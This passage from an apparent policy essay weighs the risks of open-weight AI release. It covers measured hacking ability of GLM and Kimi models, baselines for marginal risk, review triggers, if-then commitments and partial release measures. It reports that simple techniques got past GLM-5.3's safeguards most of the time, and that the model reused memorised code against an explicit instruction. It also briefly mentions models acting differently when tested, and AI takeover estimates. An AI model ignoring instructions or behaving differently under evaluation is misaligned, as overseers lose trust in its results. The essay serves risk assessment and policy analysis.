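On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it, while V4-Pro fell short of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

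The open-weight models were also cheaper to run at the prices their developers advertised.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

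An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help a great deal with a step that a model completes occasionally, but not with one that it can never complete.

AISI admits several limits. It had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it trusts the network results less. Those networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long job. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It ran the models through other companies' servers, which may charge different prices. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show the lag in biology or robotics.

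Other testers have reached similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which implies a lag of four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry compared the later GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index that combines hacking tests and found a lag of six to seven months. Because the testers used different methods, the difference between these estimates is too small to show whether the lag grew or shrank over the summer.

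A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After such a jump, a model six months behind may be much weaker than the leaders, while in a slow year it may be nearly as good. The lag is most useful to defenders, who can use it to estimate how long they have before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards.

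### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ranked it above GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
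|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get toward turning a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The last and most serious stage is taking full control.

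Kimi K3 completed the entire attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, an important result that its averages don't show. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. But if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

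Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows what each model can do rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. That difference mattered in the argument over GLM-5.3.

### GLM-5.3 and the response to Anthropic's report

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the Z.ai scores given by reporters Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind it on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model,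 and then published them.

Anthropic's researchers examined GLM-5.3 in September. It was about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without help, with 50 successes in 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, while GLM-5.3 was available to everyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

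How much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could do depends on the baseline. It could do little that Mythos Preview couldn't, but few attackers could use Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 added a great deal compared with the models they could otherwise obtain. Marginal risk should be measured against the models attackers can obtain. This baseline depends on the closed models' safeguards continuing to work, since an attacker who can trick a closed model gains less from an open one. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by using a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a clever attacker might extract.

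Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards is less persuasive than its finding about the model's ability. OpenAI had removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with a little extra training, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse. Stronger refusals would have stopped some unskilled users for a while, but not a competent group or anyone who downloaded that group's altered copy.

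Other testers mostly agreed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 more than doubles previous model's attack-code ability"). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

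A high score on familiar software may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software, which it has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which can make a planted change easy to spot. It sometimes did so even when the researchers had forbidden it to reproduce remembered code. Closed models also use remembered code.

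The main challenge to Anthropic's warning came from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. A programmer who writes as jyn agreed with the warning in *a year to fix security*, while noting that Anthropic had a financial motive to discourage people from using open models. In jyn's view, cheap models with dangerous abilities left the industry little time to find its flaws and, harder still, install the fixes.

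Lambert's observation is real evidence, but a month is a short time. Companies often discover a break-in long after it happens, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer. If a year passes and investigators still find few serious attacks involving such models, people who took the test results as a forecast of damage will need to explain why so little of it occurred.

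### A baseline that moves with each release

Judging each release by its marginal risk has a serious weakness when a field keeps releasing models, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, and Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning when they explained why gpt-oss added little risk.

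For example, suppose that a field allows any release that adds less than 5% to the existing risk, and that ten releases each add 3% to the risk left by the one before. After $n$ releases, the total increase is

$$1.03^n - 1.$$

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2nd | 3% | 6.1% |
| 5th | 3% | 15.9% |
| 10th | 3% | 34.4% |

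No release crosses the 5% limit, but together they add 34%. If each one had come just under the limit, the total would have been nearly 63%. The total can grow this way even if ten different developers each assess their own model honestly and correctly. A developer who wanted to avoid the limit could also split one large advance into several small releases.

Random error in the tests makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a tester might not be able to tell a 3% increase from no increase. Ten assessors in a row could report "no significant difference" while the increases added up.

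The models of summer 2026 did not advance in such small steps. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai reported the last figure and the two governments reported the others. A 5% limit on the increase in these scores would have caught both later models, but the baseline still moved. GLM-5.3 scored about 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 but only about 22 points higher than Kimi K3. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 therefore reduced the increase attributed to GLM-5.3 by 8 points, although GLM-5.3 itself was the same.

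A small rise in a score can also mean a large rise in danger. Suppose that an attack takes 32 steps and that a model completes each step 95% of the time, with no retries. It will finish the whole attack $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of the time. If the next model completes each step 98% of the time, that figure rises to about 52%. A test of individual steps would show only a 3-point improvement, even though the chance of a complete break-in had more than doubled. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry them, but the example still shows a good reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills.

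### Fixing the baseline, and what that gets wrong

The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that were freely available on 1 January 2026. In the example of ten releases, the second would then cross the 5% limit, and the accumulation would be clear.

But measuring from a fixed baseline can attribute existing risk to a new release. Suppose risk starts at 100, reaches about 130.5 after nine releases, and rises to 134.4 with the tenth. The total increase is 34.4, but withholding the tenth release would prevent only 3.9 of it. The rule would also block an eleventh model that was no more capable than the ninth and added no risk, even if its developer had never released anything before and had taken more care than the earlier developers.

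A strict fixed limit on open release could do harm once one developer has ignored it. Careful developers would have to withhold even models that add no further risk, while users kept downloading the careless developer's model. Researchers who study how models work would lose better-documented alternatives, with almost no effect on attackers.

The moving baseline shows what withholding this particular model would achieve, which is mainly what a developer deciding about one model needs to know. The fixed baseline shows how much open release has added since a chosen date. A field needs that measure to decide whether its general habit still makes sense, because the effect of withholding any single model can stay small forever, even as the total grows. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test each release and also review from time to time whether the cumulative trend calls for a different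 limit.

Defences can change even when the baseline for abilities is fixed. If software companies repair the flaws that today's models can exploit, a model that would have been dangerous in 2026 might be fairly harmless in 2028. An unchanged model could also become more dangerous if hospitals or power companies connected more equipment to the internet. The assessor should keep the old list of tools for comparison but estimate the harm those tools could do under present conditions.

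### What the tests leave out

OpenAI tried to anticipate how others might improve gpt-oss, but a test before release cannot include methods that nobody has invented yet. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing hacking abilities, discusses how governments could train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into far more powerful weapons. A government has more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, though it may also be able to build its own model and so need the release less. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer substantially changes a model or the tools it can use, but this cannot cover changes that strangers make in private.

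The tests are also weak evidence about real attackers. Someone may have a capable model and still not know which company to target, how to get the initial access that the simulated network provides, or how to turn stolen files into money. In June, one researcher said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that attackers' skill in using AI lagged behind their desire to use it, and that much of the AI-made attack code seen so far was not very good. That was before GLM-5.3, and attackers would need less skill to use a model that needs less direction. Still, attackers' limited skill may help explain why few attacks are known despite impressive test results.

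Most of the tests also leave out defenders. A model that can find a flaw can help the software's owner repair it, and an open-weight model lets a hospital or a small company do this on its own machines without sending private code to anyone. Saxe argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, who have used it to find and fix many flaws. Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one successful route while a defender has to guard them all, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers in the short term. ExploitBench can't settle this disagreement because it measures only attacks. A better experiment would set an attacking team against a defending team and compare how often the attack succeeds when both have the same model and when neither has it.

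David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but, as Zhang quotes him, "cannot show that it is safe." This is too pessimistic about weak models. When gpt-oss failed on every simulated network even after determined training, OpenAI had good reason to believe that it could not run a major attack alone. But Krueger's point gets stronger as models improve, because a failure then has more possible explanations, including a poor test, too small a budget or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Also in February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Four months later Z.ai openly released GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 at hacking and cannot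 be withdrawn.

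## Which signals should start a review, and which should change the default?

Tests can rarely settle whether a strong model is safe, so a field will often have to act on incomplete evidence. It needs less evidence to start a review than to change the default, because a review requires some meetings and perhaps a few weeks' delay, whereas changing the default takes papers, code or models away from everyone who would have used them well.

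### Eight candidate triggers

The ratings below are rough judgements. A false alarm here means a review that finds no reason to change anything.

| Trigger | How early it warns | Who can observe it | How easily people can game it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test result | Before release, if someone tests in time | The developer, then outside testers | Fairly easily, by testing half-heartedly | Some |
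| Accumulated marginal risk | After several releases | Someone who follows the whole field | Easily, by choosing the baseline | Some |
| Fall in the skill, cost or hardware needed for reuse | Early | Anyone who tries the technology | With difficulty | Many |
| Documented misuse | Late | Victims, investigators, journalists | With difficulty, though people can overlook it | Few |
| Defenders falling behind | Fairly early | Whoever repairs the systems under attack | Fairly easily, since many of them sell defences | Some |
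| Safeguards that fail after modification | Before release | Anyone with the weights | With difficulty | Very many |
| Revenue, investment and adoption | Sometimes years early, sometimes never | Investors, customers, the press | Fairly easily | Many |
| Fixed review date | On schedule, whatever the danger | Everyone | Only by holding an empty review | Many, but cheap |

A capability test comes closest to measuring what people fear. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, which "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on safety, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Outside testers can give the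 same warning in time only if they get the model before release. CAISI finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released it.

The amount of computing used in training is easier to obtain and available earlier, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above $10^{26}$. But Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests through later training alone, so a compute threshold could easily have treated the two models alike.

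A fall in the cost of reuse is harder to hide, since anyone can check a price. The cost of a machine that could find a DES key fell about eightyfold in two decades, and banks could have followed that decline year by year. The drawback of this signal is that most falls in cost will be good news, because cheaper technology also helps schools and small companies.

Accumulated risk is the signal most likely to prompt a review of a technology like ArduPilot, which improved in small steps. But AI developers measure risk against different baselines and shift them over time, so the total may rise without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" effect. Someone other than the developers therefore has to keep a fixed baseline.

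Documented misuse is convincing evidence, but it comes late. Militants were already fighting with small drones by the time ArduPilot's developers adopted a rule against weapons. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander nevertheless defends waiting for misuse, because governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. If criminals used open-weight models for hacking, he argues, the damage might run to billions of dollars, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks even bioterrorism would probably come with some warning, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

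The best objection, also from Alexander, is that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that the dangerous interval may pass without one. If attempts came once every five years on average and the interval lasted one year, the chance of any warning would be about 18%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and at one a year the chance would rise to 63%. Even if a warning came, the models that made the attack possible would already be on other people's computers.

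Whether defenders are keeping up depends on how quickly they can make repairs. If open-weight models reach a new hacking ability four to seven months after closed ones, and hospitals need a year to install the fixes, the hospitals will be exposed for at least five months. Repairs can take much longer than that, and the FREAK flaw was still putting websites at risk fifteen years after the export rules behind it had ended. In biology, Dario Amodei fears that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case (Anthropic, July 2026). For such reasons, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) asks, before a release, both whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready.

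Safeguards that fail after modification make a poor trigger on their own because nearly all of them fail, so the failure doesn't show which open-weight models are more worrying. Researchers recovered some of the viral ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to keep out, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that its developers had tried to erase. It would be more informative if outside experts tried hard to remove a safeguard and could not, because the field would then have a good reason to release a model it had been holding back.

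A review on a fixed date can catch dangers that nobody thought to measure. It also keeps a temporary measure from lasting longer than intended. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA work led to a planned meeting and ended within months, but the 2014 pause on some virus research had only an open-ended condition for ending and lasted for years. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to assess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). But a fast-moving field can change a lot within a year. The scores of new open-weight models on ExploitBench more than doubled between June and August 2026, so a fixed date works best alongside signals that can trigger an earlier review.

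### Why revenue can start a review but cannot justify closing

Revenue and potential harm often rise together, so a jump in revenue is a reasonable prompt for a review. Revenue can also pay for testing. A company with $100 million in sales could fund a $1 million trial with 1% of its revenue, while a volunteer project might have no budget. Investment and adoption can be earlier signals, but investors may be wrong and download counts are easy to inflate.

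But a developer's income does not make its technology more dangerous. AlphaFold 3's code, for example, would have been just as dangerous if Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic had never signed a customer. If revenue could justify keeping work closed, companies could present whatever was most profitable as a safety measure, and a company that lost its customers could justify releasing a dangerous model.

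A company may close its work to earn money, but the field should treat that as a business decision. Income is also a poor reason to exempt anyone from review. Amodei supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption makes sense only if it depends on the model's capability, because a small laboratory could also release a dangerous model.

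### If-then commitments

A trigger achieves little unless people have agreed what will follow. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes one way to do this for AI. A developer or regulator promises that if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to such a promise, since those who expect it to take decades would expect only to have to run some tests.

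Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. His "tripwire", the ability that activates the promise, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that even a determined user could not get the advice, and that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

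Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because the experiment would involve making a weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways, but that is slow and expensive. Most developers use cheap tests, such as exam questions, that are easier than the real task. A model that fails one is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that a model is near it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, which means requiring the protections once tests suggest the tripwire is close.

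He sees a case for never openly releasing a model beyond the tripwire, since anyone could remove its protections, but he leaves the question open. Some dangers might justify stronger protections for a closed model but not giving up the benefits of open weights. He also thinks such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. By that standard, they are a good fit for pathogens but not for hobby drones.

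### Where to set a threshold

Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. A risk threshold states how much expected harm is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that most thresholds in use were still qualitative or based on capabilities.

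Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to connect the two for hacking. For one kind of attack, they estimate yearly harm as

$$\text{harm} = s \times N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the chance that each succeeds, $h$ the damage from a success, and $s$ an adjustment for how the developer releases the model. They set $s$ at 1 for a public API. It is lower for gated access and can be higher than 1 for open weights. The harm a model adds is this figure minus the harm attackers would do without AI. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the input values themselves and offer the results as illustrations. For biology they found too little evidence to set a number at all.

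The equation shows why a single capability threshold cannot serve every kind of release. If open weights expose people to four times as much harm as an API does, the risk of releasing open weights becomes unacceptable at a lower level of capability.

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose an additional tripwire that doesn't depend on their harm estimates. It uses the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI used to test open-weight models. A model would trigger it by completing the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen beforehand. No model had done this before 2026. Triggering it would prompt closer scrutiny but would not determine whether the model is released.

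Under the tripwire's statistical method, a single completed attack is always enough to activate it. If a model's true success rate were 5%, ten attempts would activate the tripwire 40% of the time and fifty attempts 92% of the time. A developer could therefore make a warning less likely by running fewer attempts, so whoever sets the rule must also set the number of attempts. Kimi K3's one success in ten would have activated the tripwire if its testers used the same budget. That sensitivity is reasonable for starting a review but much too high for an automatic ban.

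### What has happened to the commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. The frameworks had some effect. For example, Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, although it was not certain its model had crossed the threshold.

By February 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The company explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from those tests that the risk was high either (Anthropic, 2026). A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

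Anthropic rewrote its policy that month and no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky, who led the revision, had foreseen part of the difficulty in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to pull ahead. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had such a clause in a footnote, but that many people still understood the promise as binding. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have brought burdensome duties or even a pause. They would rather the company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not honor, though they worry that others will use the change as an excuse.

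A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the revision, objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole industry because laboratories define safety, test themselves and interpret the results.

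Zhu compared successive versions of these frameworks from seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published an account of their changes, they failed to identify 64% of them clearly, or 30% by a looser standard. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its definitions, but one revised threshold mentioned only "historical rates", whereas the earlier version had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding, and nobody else checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu recommends that companies list every change and its direction, and a field could easily require the same for changes to its triggers.

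Developers still delay models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen the protections on its newest model. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). These decisions show that a company can act without a precise threshold. But they depend on the judgement of its leaders at the time, and a developer that has released its weights cannot add protections later.

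### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some dangerous releases

In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then concluded in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that releasing such a model openly would probably kill many people but might still do more good than harm.

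Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models at this level would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks the open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total implies an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are as large.

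Greenblatt weighs this against a lower risk of losing control of much more powerful AI later. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across the possible futures. With 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open weights would only have to reduce that figure by one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives.

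The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Greenblatt's view of the later danger. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need open weights to reduce the danger by more than 1% to offset the same number of deaths, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt accepts that the case would probably fail if he expected companies and governments to handle the later risks well. The case would also weaken if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

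A reader of Greenblatt's essay replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep the most dangerous models closed without losing much safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to research was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* puts more weight on the immediate danger. It argues that unskilled and unstable people may gain the most from a model's help, and that a company can block them from a closed model but not from one they have downloaded.

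Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, and he thinks a company that made one without an impartial decision would be acting aggressively. He wants developers to test for the danger, remove virology data from training, and press for better screening of DNA orders. He would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He expects open release to become more clearly harmful once models greatly accelerate weapons research. But he might accept even very capable open models if researchers had basically solved how to control AI.

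His argument is a good reason to separate the decision to review a default from the decision to change it. A model that might help amateurs make weapons deserves a review, even from someone who would end up releasing it. The review would need to weigh both the deaths and the research.

### A two-step rule

A field could open a review on the basis of a single easily observed signal but require stronger evidence before changing the default. The signal could be a high capability score, a sharp fall in the cost of reuse, a credible report of misuse, a jump in revenue or adoption, or a scheduled date. These signals can be crude because a false alarm does little harm. During the review, the developer could host the new model instead of releasing its weights.

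To change the default, reviewers would need evidence that the strongest version of the work that outsiders could plausibly make gives a realistic attacker substantially more ability than existing tools do. They would also need evidence that a more limited release would prevent enough harm to justify the lost benefits. Accumulated risk and the state of defences belong in this second step, because they take longer to measure and affect how much a restriction would achieve.

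The field should also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Anthropic. Otherwise the outcome will depend on which side can hold out longer. Every restriction needs an expiry date and stated conditions that would reopen the question, so that it doesn't outlast its reasons by decades.

### The rule applied to a robot control model

All the numbers in this example are invented. A group of robotics laboratories agrees on four signals in January, before any of them has a new model to release. In August, one of the laboratories finishes a model that can control many kinds of robot.

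| Signal | Level that opens a review | August |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed on an unfamiliar robot, out of 20 | 10 or more | 13 |
| Cost for a newcomer to get a robot working | Below $5,000 | $3,800 |
| Yearly sales of products using such models | Above $100 million | $40 million |
| Time since the last review | 12 months | 7 months |

The first two signals open a review. The laboratories are worried that small groups without robotics training could use the model to attack people. They expect 20 attempts a year and average damage of $5 million for each success. If the model raises the success rate by $u$, open release adds harm of $20 \times u \times 5$, or $100u$, in millions of dollars a year. They estimate that hosting the model would allow a tenth of that harm. Open release would bring yearly benefits of $20 million, and hosting $12 million. The net values are

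$$\text{open: } 20 - 100u, \qquad \text{hosted: } 12 - 10u.$$

The two are equal when $u = 8/90$, or about 9 percentage points. The laboratories have now turned a judgement about risk into a threshold they can test, as Koessler and colleagues advise, and they write it down before the trial begins.

The trial uses a harmless task of similar difficulty: getting a robot to deliver a beanbag to a marked dummy in an unfamiliar building. Forty teams use existing open tools, and four (10%) succeed. Another forty use the new model after an expert has removed its safeguards, and 18 (45%) succeed. The increase is 35 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 17 to 53. Even the low end is above the 9-point threshold, so the laboratories host the model. Their best estimate is that open release would have lost $15 million a year, while hosting gains $8.5 million.

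The decision would be harder if only eight teams had succeeded with the new model, because the increase would be 10 points, with a margin of error from about −5 to 26. Even with 200 teams on each side, the same success rates would give a range of 3 to 17. The laboratories have therefore agreed that after an unclear result they will host the model for at most six months while they gather more evidence, and then follow the best estimate.

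The following spring, sales reach $120 million, which triggers another review. The calculation doesn't include sales, so the decision stays the same unless the review finds something else.

Two other developments could change the decision to keep the model closed. If buildings installed defences that cut the average damage from $5 million to $1 million, the threshold would rise to about 44 points, and the laboratories could release the model openly even though it was just as capable. Alternatively, if a foreign developer released a similar model and teams using it succeeded 40% of the time, the hosted model would add only 5 points, and keeping it closed would no longer be worthwhile. The total increase since January would still be 35 points, but the laboratories could no longer reduce it by withholding anything, so their best remaining option would be to help people defend themselves.

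## Who should decide, and what can they do short of closing?

The robotics laboratories in the invented example hosted their model instead of publishing its weights, which preserved $12 million of a possible $20 million in yearly benefits. Hosting is one of several ways to release less without closing altogether. Each has a downside for someone, so it matters who chooses.

### Partial measures and their costs

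| Measure | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Everyone gets the full work in the end | Months of delay, wasted if nobody studies the early versions |
| Delay until defenders have prepared | The same | Someone has to pick the defenders who go first, and everyone else waits |
| Gated access | Approved people can study the full work | Everyone else is shut out, and a single leak ends the arrangement |
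| Leaving out hazardous training data | Open weights for most purposes | A worse tool for the scientists who work closest to the danger |
| Releasing a weaker version | Cheap, private, adaptable tools for ordinary use | People who need the best model depend on its owner |

Staged release is worth the delay only if the developer learns something between stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and studied misuse during that time. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a view that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Few developers now have that long. Between June and August 2026, three open-weight models came out, each better at hacking than the one before. At that pace, a developer who spread a release over nine months would have ended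 up studying a model that attackers no longer wanted.

A delay for defenders has the narrower aim of letting people fix their systems before attackers get the model. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to join the government in choosing "trusted partners" and to give those partners early access. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A large software company can do a lot with two weeks' notice, but a delay meant to protect a rural hospital has to be much longer than most developers would like.

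Meta tried gated access in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each group has a 0.2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 50 groups and about 63% with 500. Gated access can therefore work for a few laboratories or for a short time, but a developer who wants to serve a whole research field for years should expect a leak.

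Leaving hazardous data out of training avoids that problem because the published files contain less hazardous information to leak. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The protection also seems to vary between kinds of model, since researchers partly reversed the effect of filtering in Evo 2.

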